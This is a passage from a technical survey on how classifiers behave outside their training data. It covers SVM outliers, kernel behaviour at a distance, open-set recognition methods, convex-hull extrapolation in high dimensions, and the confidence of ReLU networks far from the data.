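Wang and Thrampoulidis assume normal distributions. Their conditions for the two methods to coincide exclude data with much more variance in one direction than in all the others. For such data they bound the error of least squares but not of the SVM. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) allow heavier tails, wrong labels and inputs of very different lengths. They mainly require the noise vectors of different examples to be nearly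 perpendicular. If only the first four moments of the noise are finite, their guarantee requires a number of variables on the order of n².

### Distant outliers in high dimension

A distant point does not necessarily distort a least-squares classifier when there are many variables. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* considers outliers in directions perpendicular to the difference between the class means. Each outlier has its own direction, so a small component of w along that direction is enough to give it a score of 1. The farther away the outlier is, the smaller this component can be. In the first example, the point at 30 lay along the only direction available, which also separates the classes.

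Let Δ be the squared distance between the class means, and let one class contain m outliers, each at an expected squared distance D from the midpoint of those means. As the number of variables grows with the number of examples fixed, all the training points remain support vectors if D/m is above Δ/4, and least squares and the SVM have the same boundary. Below this threshold, the non-outliers in the class with outliers stop being support vectors. Least squares still fits their labels exactly, so the two boundaries differ.

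In a simulation with 20,000 variables, ten ordinary examples per class and D = 2Δ, the change occurred at eight outliers, as the theory predicts. With one outlier, the ordinary examples had 71% of the contaminated class's total multiplier weight. Their share fell to 26% with four outliers, less than 1% with eight, and zero with ten.

Both methods can also fail on the same data. In another simulation, a single outlier had D = 0.35Δ, which is above the threshold, so least squares and the SVM should have the same boundary. The SVM misclassified 95% of new examples from the class without outliers. At this distance, w needs a large component in the outlier's own direction to give the outlier a score of 1. Raising the intercept b allows a smaller w, but it shifts the whole boundary toward the other class.

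## Kernel support vector machines far from the data

The linear classifiers of the previous section have scores that grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If we replace the dot products in the SVM's dual problem with a kernel k, the score becomes

f(x) = α₁y₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙyₙk(xₙ, x) + b.

The decision function at x is the constant b plus a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the support vectors, since α is zero for all other training points. The class of a remote input therefore depends on how the kernel behaves at large distances.

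### Fading and growing kernels

The Gaussian kernel for SVMs is usually written as k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ = 1/(2ℓ²) and ℓ is the length scale used earlier. A larger γ makes the similarity fade faster with distance. With γ = 1, the similarity is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.02 at distance 2 and 0.0001 at distance 3. Far from all the support vectors, the decision function approaches b, much as Gaussian-kernel regression returns to its prior mean. Every remote input, in every direction, therefore gets the class given by the sign of b.

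Suppose class +1 consists of the points −2 and 2, and class −1 of the single point 0. With γ = 1, the hard-margin solution has α = 0.68 for each outer point, α = 1.37 for the middle one, and b = 0.34. The boundaries are at −0.94 and 0.94, and the classifier assigns every point beyond them to class +1. At x = 5 the score is within 0.0001 of b. The logistic conversion turns this score into a confidence of 0.58, which stays the same as the input moves farther away, whereas the confidence of a linear classifier approaches 1. If we swap the labels, b becomes −0.34 and remote inputs still get the class of the outer points.

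A polynomial kernel, (x·x′ + 1)ᵖ, grows with distance instead. On the same three points with p = 2, the score is x²/2 − 1, which is 11.5 at x = 5 and 1,249 at x = 50. Far from the data, the terms of degree p in the score dominate. If p is odd, these terms have opposite signs in opposite directions, so the regions assigned to both classes extend to infinity unless the terms cancel.

### Open-space risk

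The class an SVM assigns to remote inputs matters most when some of those inputs belong to none of the training classes. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) give the example of a classifier that has learned to distinguish dogs from frogs and birds. The SVM labels a picture of a raccoon a dog if it is on the dog side of the boundary, even if it is far from all the training images. This happens because there are no training points beyond the dogs, away from the boundary, to limit the dog region.

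To measure the problem, Scheirer and colleagues define the open-space risk. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts an input as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, the region far from known examples, and let S be a large ball that contains O and the positive training examples. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space:

R = ∫_O f(x)dx / ∫_S f(x)dx.

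Suppose all the training data for a linear classifier lie in a ball of radius r, and open space is the region between this ball and a larger one of radius R₀ with the same centre. If the boundary passes through the centre, the classifier accepts half of each ball, so the open-space risk in d dimensions is 1 − (r/R₀)ᵈ. When R₀ = 10r, the risk is 0.99 in the plane and 0.999 in three dimensions, and it approaches 1 as R₀ grows.

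This risk is a ratio of volumes, not the probability of an error. Scheirer and colleagues describe their formula as only one possible definition and justify it by the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely where nothing is known. However, real unknown objects are not spread evenly over the input space; a raccoon, for example, may well resemble a dog. A classifier that accepts hardly anything has little open-space risk but is useless, so Scheirer and colleagues propose minimising the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted measure of training error.

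### The 1-vs-set machine

Their 1-vs-set machine adds a second plane behind the class of interest. It trains a linear SVM and then accepts only inputs whose score lies between a lower and an upper limit. Geometrically, the accepted region is a slab between two parallel planes. The planes start out just enclosing the positive training examples, and a search then moves them from one training score to the next. The search reduces the training error plus a penalty whose main part is

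T/W + W/T,

where T is the thickness of the slab and W is the width of the positive class in the same direction. This part is smallest at T = W, where it equals 2. A slab half or twice as thick gives 2.5. Further terms let the user weight the space next to each plane.

A final step moves the planes off the training scores. If the far plane is already at the outermost score, it moves outward by a chosen multiple of W (4W in most of the experiments). This leaves considerable room for new members of the class.

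In the six-point example that introduced the SVM, the boundary was x₁ + x₂ = 4 and the scores of class +1 ran from 1 to 3. The initial slab is the strip where x₁ + x₂ is between 6 and 10. The point (100, 100) has a score of 98, so it is now outside the accepted region, and it stays outside even if the far plane moves out by four slab widths, to a score of 11. But (100, −92) has a score of 2, so it is inside the slab, although the nearest training point is about 134 units away.

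Within a disc of radius 100 around the origin, the strip covers 1.8% of the area and the SVM's half-plane covers about 48%. The strip's share tends to zero as the disc grows, so Scheirer and colleagues assign the slab an open-space risk of zero in the limit. This compares the slab with the whole ball, but their original definition compares the accepted open space with the accepted region. By that measure the slab's risk approaches 1 too, because almost all of a long slab is far from the data. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) and *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) both conclude that some open-space risk remains because the slab is unbounded.

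Scheirer and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 88 kinds of object. They trained each classifier to recognize one class from the Caltech 256 collection, with a few other classes as negative examples. The test included negative images from all the other classes, taken from another collection, ImageNet. They compared the methods by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's images that the classifier accepts). Accuracy would be misleading because a classifier that finds only one of 100 positive images but correctly rejects 100,000 negative ones is 99.9% accurate.

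With only three negative classes in training, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than a linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than a Gaussian-kernel SVM. Its F-measure was also significantly higher, so it did not achieve this by rejecting everything. But the Gaussian-kernel SVM used the software's default settings and might have done better with a tuned width.

Scheirer and colleagues trained a 1-vs-set machine and a linear SVM to recognise the faces of 12 people. When the test included only those 12, the two classifiers had similar F-measures, which suggests that the 1-vs-set machine loses little performance on known classes. When they added up to 82 impostors, the 1-vs-set machine was significantly better.

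### When a Gaussian kernel accepts only a bounded region

A Gaussian-kernel SVM can bound the accepted region without a second plane. In *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) prove that the region classified as positive is bounded if b is negative and unbounded if b is positive. This follows from the limit described above, because the score has the same sign as b beyond some distance from the support vectors. The argument also applies to other kernels that approach zero with distance.

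Mendes Júnior and colleagues state that the positive region is bounded "if and only if b is negative", but this needs a qualification when the constant term b is exactly zero. The score then approaches zero far from the data, and its sign there can depend on the direction. With one training point in each class, at 0 and 2, b is zero by symmetry and each class gets an infinite half-line. With other data, a classifier without a constant term can have a bounded positive region.

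A bounded region can still be large. Let A be the sum of α over the positive support vectors, and let d be the distance from an input to the nearest of them. Their contribution to the score is at most A·exp(−γd²). If b is negative, the score can be positive only if this contribution exceeds |b|, so every accepted input satisfies

d < √(ln(A/|b|)/γ).

If A/|b| is 8 and γ is 1, the limit is 1.44. Dividing b by 1,000 only doubles the limit, to about 3.0, whereas reducing γ to 0.01 makes it ten times as large. The extent of the region therefore depends mainly on the width of the kernel.

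A narrow kernel creates the opposite problem, particularly with many variables. The squared distance between two independent inputs with 100 standard normal variables is typically about 200. With γ = 1, their similarity is about e⁻²⁰⁰, so practically every new example gets the score b, even if it comes from a known class. With γ = 1/100, the similarity is about 0.14, which is more useful.

### The open-set support vector machine

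Mendes Júnior and colleagues make b negative by adding it to the objective:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + λb,

with the same constraints as the ordinary soft-margin SVM. In *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2022), the later journal version, they call the method the open-set SVM. The only change to the dual problem is that Σ αᵢyᵢ must equal λ instead of zero, so the positive support vectors have a larger total weight than the negative ones. Since no αᵢ may exceed C, λ can be at most C times the number of positive training examples. At that maximum the constraints fix every αᵢ and leave nothing to optimise.

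The algorithm selects λ by testing a grid of values on validation data and excludes any value that gives a nonnegative b. If b is nonnegative when the classifier is retrained on all the data, the user has to increase λ. This never happened in the experiments.

In the example with class +1 at −2 and 2 and class −1 at 0, b becomes negative once λ exceeds about 1. The table shows which positive inputs each method assigns to class +1. The regions for negative inputs are mirror images.

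| Method | b | Accepted inputs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, γ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 and above |
| Same SVM, b lowered after training | −0.34 | 1.45 to 2.83 |
| Open-set SVM, γ = 1, λ = 2 | −0.34 | 1.07 to 3.17 |

Lowering b after training also bounds the region, but it reduces the score at 2 from 1 to 0.32. The open-set SVM adjusts the support vectors' weights as well, so all three training points keep a signed margin of 1 and the accepted region is wider. It still rejects some members of known classes that the ordinary SVM would classify correctly, such as a new member of class +1 at x = 3.5.

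For more than two classes, Mendes Júnior and colleagues train one classifier per class against all the others, and label an input unknown if every classifier rejects it. In their tests, they trained on 3, 6, 9 or 12 known classes, chosen at random ten times for each number, and used other classes as unknowns. The data sets included handwritten digits, letters, photographs and network traffic. The open-set SVM ranked first on most performance measures. Two methods based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, were close behind.

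The main measures combine performance on known and unknown classes. One is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. A classifier that rejects everything scores zero on this measure, but would score 0.5 on the ordinary average. A method that ranks first on such a measure balances known and unknown classes well, but its rank does not show how much accuracy it lost on known classes.

Across 22 data sets, b was already negative in 98.5% of the ordinary SVMs trained on one class against the rest. Mendes Júnior and colleagues suggest that this is because the many negative examples tend to surround the positive ones, like the outer points in the example with swapped labels. In an artificial data set with a ring-shaped class around two others, b was positive for the ring. Among SVMs trained on pairs of classes, b was negative in only 50.3%. We would expect about half, because the choice of which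 class counts as positive is arbitrary and swapping the labels reverses the sign of b.

The figure of 98.5% is less reassuring for a complete system, because a single classifier with a positive b makes the region of known classes unbounded. If the signs of b were independent across classifiers, about 17% of systems with 12 classes would have an unbounded region. In the other systems, the ordinary SVMs already reject all sufficiently remote inputs, so any advantage of the open-set SVM must come from inputs closer to the data.

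### Learning the region of the data itself

Sometimes there are no useful negative examples at all. Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues, in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine*, mention images of the retina, where normal cases are easier to collect than abnormal ones. The one-class SVM, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced, learns a region that contains most of the examples of a single class. In the space defined by the kernel, it finds the hyperplane that separates these examples from the origin with the largest margin:

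minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ  subject to  w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here m is the number of training examples and Φ(x) is the representation of x in the kernel's space. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the fraction of training examples outside the region and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors. The classifier accepts an input if

α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₘk(xₘ, x) ≥ ρ,

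where the weights add up to one and none exceeds 1/(νm). With ν = 1 all the weights must be equal, and for a Gaussian kernel the left side is then proportional to a kernel density estimate, a standard smooth estimate of the probability density.

In a one-class SVM, −ρ takes the place of b. With a Gaussian kernel, the threshold ρ is positive, so the accepted region is always bounded. With a linear kernel, the accepted region is a half-space.

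The result depends heavily on the kernel's width. If we train a one-class SVM only on the points −2 and 2, with γ = 1, it accepts almost nothing except those two points. With γ = 0.1, it accepts the whole interval from −2 to 2, including 0, which belongs to the other class in the earlier example. Without negative examples, we cannot tell from the training data which region is better. Scheirer and colleagues also report that Gaussian kernels often make one-class SVMs overfit, and that this has limited their use in computer vision.

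Fragoso and colleagues tested one-class methods on a data set of 20,000 printed capital letters. They trained each classifier on one letter and tested whether it could distinguish that letter from the other 25. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. With a Gaussian kernel, the one-class SVM had a median score of only 0.07 over the 26 letters. Support vector data description, which encloses the data in a ball in the kernel's space, reached 0.11, and a kernel density estimate reached 0.18. Since the one-class SVM with ν = 1 also computes a density estimate, part of its disadvantage probably comes from the choice of width and threshold.

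The paper's own method, the one-class slab SVM, adds an upper limit on the score and reached 0.39. With a linear kernel it reached 0.14, against 0.02 for the ordinary one-class SVM. When the kernel is Gaussian, the upper limit does not help reject remote inputs, because their scores are close to zero, so the improvement must come from inputs nearer to the data.

The Weibull-calibrated SVM combines a one-class SVM with an ordinary one. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* explains that an input goes to the second SVM only if the first accepts it. The second stage uses the negative examples and converts its scores into probabilities with a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Mendes Júnior and colleagues attribute the guarantee of a bounded region to the one-class stage. PI-SVM, a related method, has no such stage. It fits a Weibull distribution to the lowest scores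 of the positive training examples. If b lies within the range of those scores, PI-SVM can accept an unbounded region, because every sufficiently remote input has a score close to b.

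## How often new inputs fall outside the convex hull

With hundreds of input variables, the behaviour of a fitted function outside the convex hull matters because almost every new input falls there, even if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. With one input variable, new inputs rarely fall outside the hull.

### Simulated data

Balestriero and colleagues used 500,000 trials to estimate the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N training points, when all the points come from the same normal distribution in d dimensions. The new point has an even chance of falling inside with about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. The number needed grows exponentially with d.

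Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and many researchers suppose that they lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. This does not by itself make new photographs likely to fall inside the hull, because the number of training points needed depends on the dimension of the data's affine hull, not the dimension of the manifold. Balestriero and colleagues tested points on a winding curve, where a single number fixes the position of each point, and the required number of training points still grew exponentially with d. When they instead placed four-dimensional normal data on a flat inside a space of five to seven dimensions, the extra dimensions made no difference.

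A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve whose affine hull is the whole plane. A new point on the circle is always outside the convex hull of training points on the same circle, unless it coincides with one of them, but it may be only just outside. With 100 evenly spaced training points and a radius of 1, its distance to the convex hull is at most 0.0005.

### How many points it takes to enclose a new one

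A 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi concerns N points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that all N points are corners of their own convex hull approaches 1 for N slightly below 2^(d/2), and 0 once N exceeds 2^(d/2) by a factor slightly larger than d^(3/4). Balestriero and colleagues also quote this theorem, but they state it for a different event, that a new point is inside the hull. In their version, the probability of that event approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is below it.

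If even one point lies inside the hull of the others, the points are not all corners. By symmetry, the probability that a new point falls outside the hull of N others equals the expected share of corners among all N + 1 points. A new point is therefore likely to fall inside only if most of the points are not corners, which requires far more points than getting a single one inside the hull of the others.

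We can estimate how many from the volume of a cap. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and the new point is at distance r from its centre. The hyperplane through the new point, perpendicular to the radius, cuts a cap off the ball. If no training point is in the cap, the new point is outside the hull. The cap's share of the ball's volume is roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2).

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is close to its surface. A random point in a ball of radius 1 is within distance r of the centre with probability rᵈ. The hyperplane through a new point, perpendicular to its radius, cuts a cap off the ball, and the point is outside the convex hull if the cap contains no training points. If the new point is at distance r and we write rᵈ as e^(−t), then 1 − r² is about 2t/d, and the cap's share of the volume is about (2t/d)^(d/2). The cap is likely to contain a training point only if the number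 of training points, N, exceeds (d/2t)^(d/2). With N = (d/2)^(d/2), this is true only when t is above 1, which is the case for e^(−1), or 37%, of new points.

If the cap is empty, the point is outside the hull, but it can also be outside when the cap is occupied. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that the estimate is still correct in the limit, where the hull of (d/2x)^(d/2) points contains on average a share e^(−x) of the ball. For normally distributed points, *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the change occurs around e^(d/2) points. An earlier version of the paper by Balestriero and colleagues gave 2^(d/2)/d for this case too.

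| Dimensions | Theorem as quoted | Uniform in a ball | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 10¹⁰ | 22,000 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10⁸⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |

The formulas in the last two columns apply in the limit of large d, and they are too low for moderate d. In seven dimensions, for example, e^(d/2) is 33, compared with the 250 points in the simulation. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion, because enclosing a new point takes even more data than the quoted theorem implies.

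### Images and network features

Balestriero and colleagues then measured the share of test images inside the hull for three standard collections: MNIST, CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). To vary the number of dimensions, they either kept only the central pixels of each image or shrank the whole image. The share fell roughly exponentially as the number of dimensions rose to 147, which is only 19% of the dimensions of a full MNIST image and 5% of those of a full CIFAR image.

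If all images are purely black and white, a new image is inside the convex hull of the training set only if the training set contains an exact copy of it. When every pixel is 0 or 1, a weighted average of training images can equal 0 or 1 at a pixel only if all the images with positive weight have that same value there. An average that matches the new image at every pixel can therefore include only copies of it. MNIST digits are close to this case because they are mostly black and white, with some grey along the edges of the strokes.

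A neural network applies its final classifier to features, which are numbers its earlier layers compute from the image, rather than to the pixels. New images might still be inside the hull in this feature space. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier that produces 512 features, by selecting 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for each number of features, with a random linear projection of the pixels for comparison.

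| Images | Random projection | Untrained ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

With 30 features of the trained network, 14% of MNIST, 0% of CIFAR and 1% of ImageNet test images were inside the convex hull of the training set. The MNIST figure varied by about 12 percentage points with the choice of features. The shares cannot be higher with all 512 features, because a weighted average of training images' feature vectors that matches a test image on every feature also matches it on any 30 of them.

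The steep fall is about what we would expect from normally distributed features. Between 10 and 30 dimensions, e^(d/2) rises from about 150 to 3.3 million, a range that includes the sizes of the training sets, which contained between 50,000 and a million images.

Nobody seems to have published such measurements for recent large models, but the result is easy to predict. For normally distributed data in 1,000 dimensions, e^(d/2) is about 10²¹⁷. Unless a model's features nearly all lie on a flat of a few dozen dimensions, practically no new input can be inside the hull.

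Two-dimensional plots of features can make points outside the convex hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular plotting methods to the corners of a hypercube, each of which is outside the hull of the others. None of the plots preserved this property, and corners often appeared in the middle of the others.

### How far outside the images are

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, also found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull of its training set. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 from the hull. He compares this with the hull's diameter of 13,621 and describes the extrapolation as moderate.

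Distances from the hull look small compared with the diameter because the diameter is the distance between the two most dissimilar training images. It is almost as large as the distance between an entirely black and an entirely white image, which is 14,134. The average distance between two training images is 4,838, and the farthest test image is about 72% of that distance from the hull.

Moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull changes it visibly, mostly in the object it shows. In one case, this nearest point was a weighted average of only 26 training images. The nearest single training image is usually much farther away and differs from the test image in ways that have little to do with the object. Yousefzadeh also says that shuffling the pixels of all the images would increase the distances by orders of magnitude, and concludes that test images are closely related to the training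 set. The increase cannot be that large for the farthest images, since no two points in the pixel space are more than 14,134 apart.

An input's distances to the hulls of individual classes help predict its label. According to Yousefzadeh, he and Furong Huang had earlier used these distances to label more than 98.5% of MNIST test images correctly. That is fewer than 150 errors, similar to the error counts of the support vector machines in Haffner's experiments. They described each image by 100 wavelet coefficients, which measure patterns of brightness at different scales.

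Yousefzadeh repeated the hull test on the features of a residual network (the same type as ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10. Its last hidden layer has only 64 features, but all test images were still outside the hull of the training images. This is not surprising, because e^(64/2) is about 8 × 10¹³, far more than the 50,000 images in the training set.

Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, finds that in this feature space 78.3% of test images are closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary. When he moved every test image to the nearest point of the hull in feature space, the network's accuracy did not change. Doing the same in pixel space reduced it from above 90% to 33%. In feature space, 78% of the training images that form the nearest point belong to the same class as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space. So the network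 has to extrapolate in both spaces, but in feature space a decision boundary rarely lies between a test image and the hull.

### Does extrapolation require extra parameters?

Yousefzadeh uses these measurements to explain why neural networks need so many parameters. If test inputs are outside the hull, accuracy depends on how the decision boundaries extend there. He argues that a model with just enough parameters to fit the training data leaves no freedom to shape this extension. Having more parameters than that, called over-parameterisation, would then be necessary for good predictions but not sufficient, because many extensions fit the training data equally well and the training method has to select one.

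His example is a set of points in the plane that belong to two classes. The curve

y = 10⁻⁵(x + 20)(x + 17)(x + 10)(x + 5)x(x − 2)(x − 9)

separates them perfectly. It has degree 7, and it stays within 100 units of zero between x = −20 and x = 9. At x = 12 it has already reached 1,249. Suppose we know from another source that the true boundary continues differently. To change the curve outside the hull while keeping its shape inside, Yousefzadeh says, we have to raise its degree.

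He also trained ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and their input, on the same kind of data. Networks with 2, 5 and 10 units could not separate the classes, and networks with 30 units barely could. Three 30-unit networks, trained in different ways, had boundaries that differed slightly inside the hull and also varied outside it. As he increased the number of units from 50 to 200, the networks produced more separate boundaries inside and outside the hull.

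This experiment shows that larger networks can extrapolate in more ways, though not necessarily more accurately. The networks with 30 units are evidence against the strict form of the claim, since they had barely enough capacity and still varied outside the hull. Straight lines can also vary there, as in the six-point example for support vector machines.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) offers some indirect support for the claim. It reports that test inputs require negligible extrapolation in tasks where deep learning has no advantage over simple models. But such tasks may also have fewer variables or simpler relations between them, and either could explain why simple models do well.

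### Testing the lemma

*Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), a short work in progress, attempts a proof for polynomials. It calls two functions ε-equal on a region if they differ by less than ε everywhere in it. Let f be a lowest-degree polynomial that separates two sets of points. Lemma 6.2 states that if another polynomial h is ε-equal to f on the convex hull of these points but "arbitrarily not ε-equal" to it on the rest of the domain, then h must have a higher degree than f.

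Read literally, this is false. Take one input variable, rescaled so that the hull is the interval from −1 to 1, and let

h = f + 0.9ε·Tₙ,

where Tₙ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. Since Tₙ stays between −1 and 1 on the interval, h and f differ there by at most 0.9ε. At x = 1.5, with n = 7, they differ by about 379ε. Adding Tₙ does not raise the degree. If ε is smaller than the distance by which f clears the training points, h separates the two sets as well. With several variables, the same construction works along any direction in which the domain extends far enough beyond the hull.

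The lemma becomes true if "arbitrarily" means "by any amount we like". If h has degree at most n, then so does h − f, and by Chebyshev's inequality the difference cannot exceed ε·|Tₙ(x)| outside the interval. For n = 7 and x = 1.5, this limit is 421.5ε. Degree 8 is necessary and sufficient to move the function by 1,000ε at that point. A polynomial of the lowest degree therefore allows some control over the continuation, and extra degrees allow more.

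Even in this form, the lemma only limits how much we can change a polynomial that gives wrong values outside the data. If the smallest family that fits the data already gives correct values there, as the parabola did for y = x² in an earlier section, no extra parameters are needed. Yousefzadeh extends the argument to neural networks by saying that approximating higher-degree polynomials requires larger networks, but he does not derive how many parameters a given continuation beyond the data would need.

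### Membership and distance as signs of difficulty

If nearly every test input is outside the hull, being outside cannot explain why a network classifies some inputs correctly and others wrongly. Balestriero and colleagues draw this conclusion and call for a better geometric definition of extrapolation. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* acknowledges that the hull test would classify most points in a high-dimensional space as out-of-distribution.

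Whether an input is inside the hull can also depend on differences too small to matter. Rescaling the data along any direction does not move a point into or out of the hull, so a variable that hardly varies counts as much as any other. If we add 100 columns of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to a data set with one useful variable, almost every new input will be outside the hull, but usually by no more than about 0.01.

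The usual reply is to measure distance from the training set instead of hull membership. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) compares the two measures in the feature space of trained networks. Test inputs far from the training set were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and the paper concludes that hull membership is unimportant. The circle with 100 training points is consistent with this. Its centre is inside the hull but at distance 1 from every training point, whereas a new point on the circle is outside the hull but at most 0.03 from the nearest training point. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that most predictions of deep networks are close to interpolation along the manifold, even though they are extrapolation as defined by the hull.

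Distance from the hull can identify some difficult images. One CIFAR-10 test image shows a bird between parallel wires, unlike any bird in the training set. In Yousefzadeh's feature space, the image is 2.14 from the hull and only 0.37 from a decision boundary. After he erased the wires, the image was 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from the boundary.

An input close to the hull can still be misclassified. Yousefzadeh also examined adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. One alteration reduced an image's distance to the hull from 0.845 to 0.640 and its distance to the nearest decision boundary from 2.494 to 0.0001. He therefore considers both distances when looking for ambiguous images. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) uses the distance to each class's hull. It treats an input as excessive extrapolation if even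 the nearest class is far away, and as ambiguous if two classes are equally near.

These distances take a lot of computation when there are many examples and features. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) accepts that a prediction may still be trustworthy slightly outside the convex hull, and replaces the exact distance with a measure based on the affine hull that takes less computation.

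Ordinary distance can also be the wrong measure. *Machine-Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating the Search of Stable Ternary Alloys* (2023) found that alloy structures with large errors were not much farther from the nearest training example than the others. Averaging the distance over the atoms of each structure worked better, accounting for 51% of the variation in the errors, but the standard deviation of the model's prediction accounted for 84%. Unlike the distance, the standard deviation depends on the fitted coefficients, so it can give more weight to the features that affect the prediction.

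*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. It defines two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect their outputs in similar ways. A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST recognised printed versions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Its accuracy was higher for printed digits that were more similar to the training images in this sense.

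## What neural networks output far from the data

Test images outside the convex hull of a training set are usually still fairly close to it. Farther away, a neural network's output depends on the type of its units and how its layers combine them. ReLU networks are the simplest case.

### Linear regions and rays

At any input, each hidden unit of a ReLU network either is active and passes its input on unchanged, or outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, every layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network computes v·x + a for some fixed v and a. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a linear region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, and therefore finitely many linear regions.

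Every region is convex. A first-layer unit is active on one side of a hyperplane and inactive on the other, so the first layer's pattern restricts x to an intersection of half-spaces. Within that intersection, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of x, so the second layer's pattern adds more half-spaces to the intersection. Later layers do the same.

A ray from the origin consists of the points αx for all α ≥ 0. It cannot leave a convex region and come back, because the region would have to contain the whole segment in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one, and from there on the network's output is a linear function of α. For example, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) is zero for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1, and equals 2 − x after that.

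### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, apply this to classifiers. A classifier with K classes computes K scores and usually turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(fₖ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. In the last region along a ray, the score of class l at αx is α·(vₗ·x) + aₗ. Let k be the class with the largest vₗ·x. Its probability is then

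1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + aₗ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Every (vₖ − vₗ)·x is positive, so the exponentials approach zero as α grows and the confidence approaches 1.

The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest vₗ·x. If no two classes have the same v in any region, two classes tie only when x is perpendicular to the difference of their vectors. Such directions have zero volume, so the confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction.

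Suppose a two-class classifier's score is zero at the start of a ray and rises by 0.5 per unit of distance. Its confidence is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. A linear support vector machine's score grows in the same way. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the scores by a constant called the temperature. This only increases the distance at which the classifier reaches a given confidence. With a temperature of 10, the confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 100 instead of 10.

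Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having two classes with the same v in a region, unless its output is constant there. But small networks can have such constant regions. If there is only one input variable and all first-layer weights are positive, every unit in that layer is inactive when the input is very negative, so the output is constant. *Exactness at Inference* reports that one of 15 small regression networks using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, ended up with only positive weights.

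Hein and colleagues also prove the opposite behaviour for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of Gaussian kernels centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the scores approach zero, so with K classes each class's probability approaches 1/K. For example, if there are ten classes, γ = 1 and, for any two classes, the absolute differences between their kernel weights add up to at most 10, then every class probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input more than 2.2 from all the training points. These networks have no constant term. If they had one, the limit would depend on its value, as it does for a Gaussian-kernel SVM.

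### Training against high confidence

Pixel values have a fixed range, so valid images cannot lie arbitrarily far along a ray. Within this range, training can lower the network's confidence. CEDA, a method from Hein and colleagues, fills half of each training batch with noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. It adds the logarithm of the highest class probability on these images to the loss. This term is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability. A stronger version, ACET, first searches for a high-confidence variant of each noise image, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then lowers the confidence on that variant.

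The table shows the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
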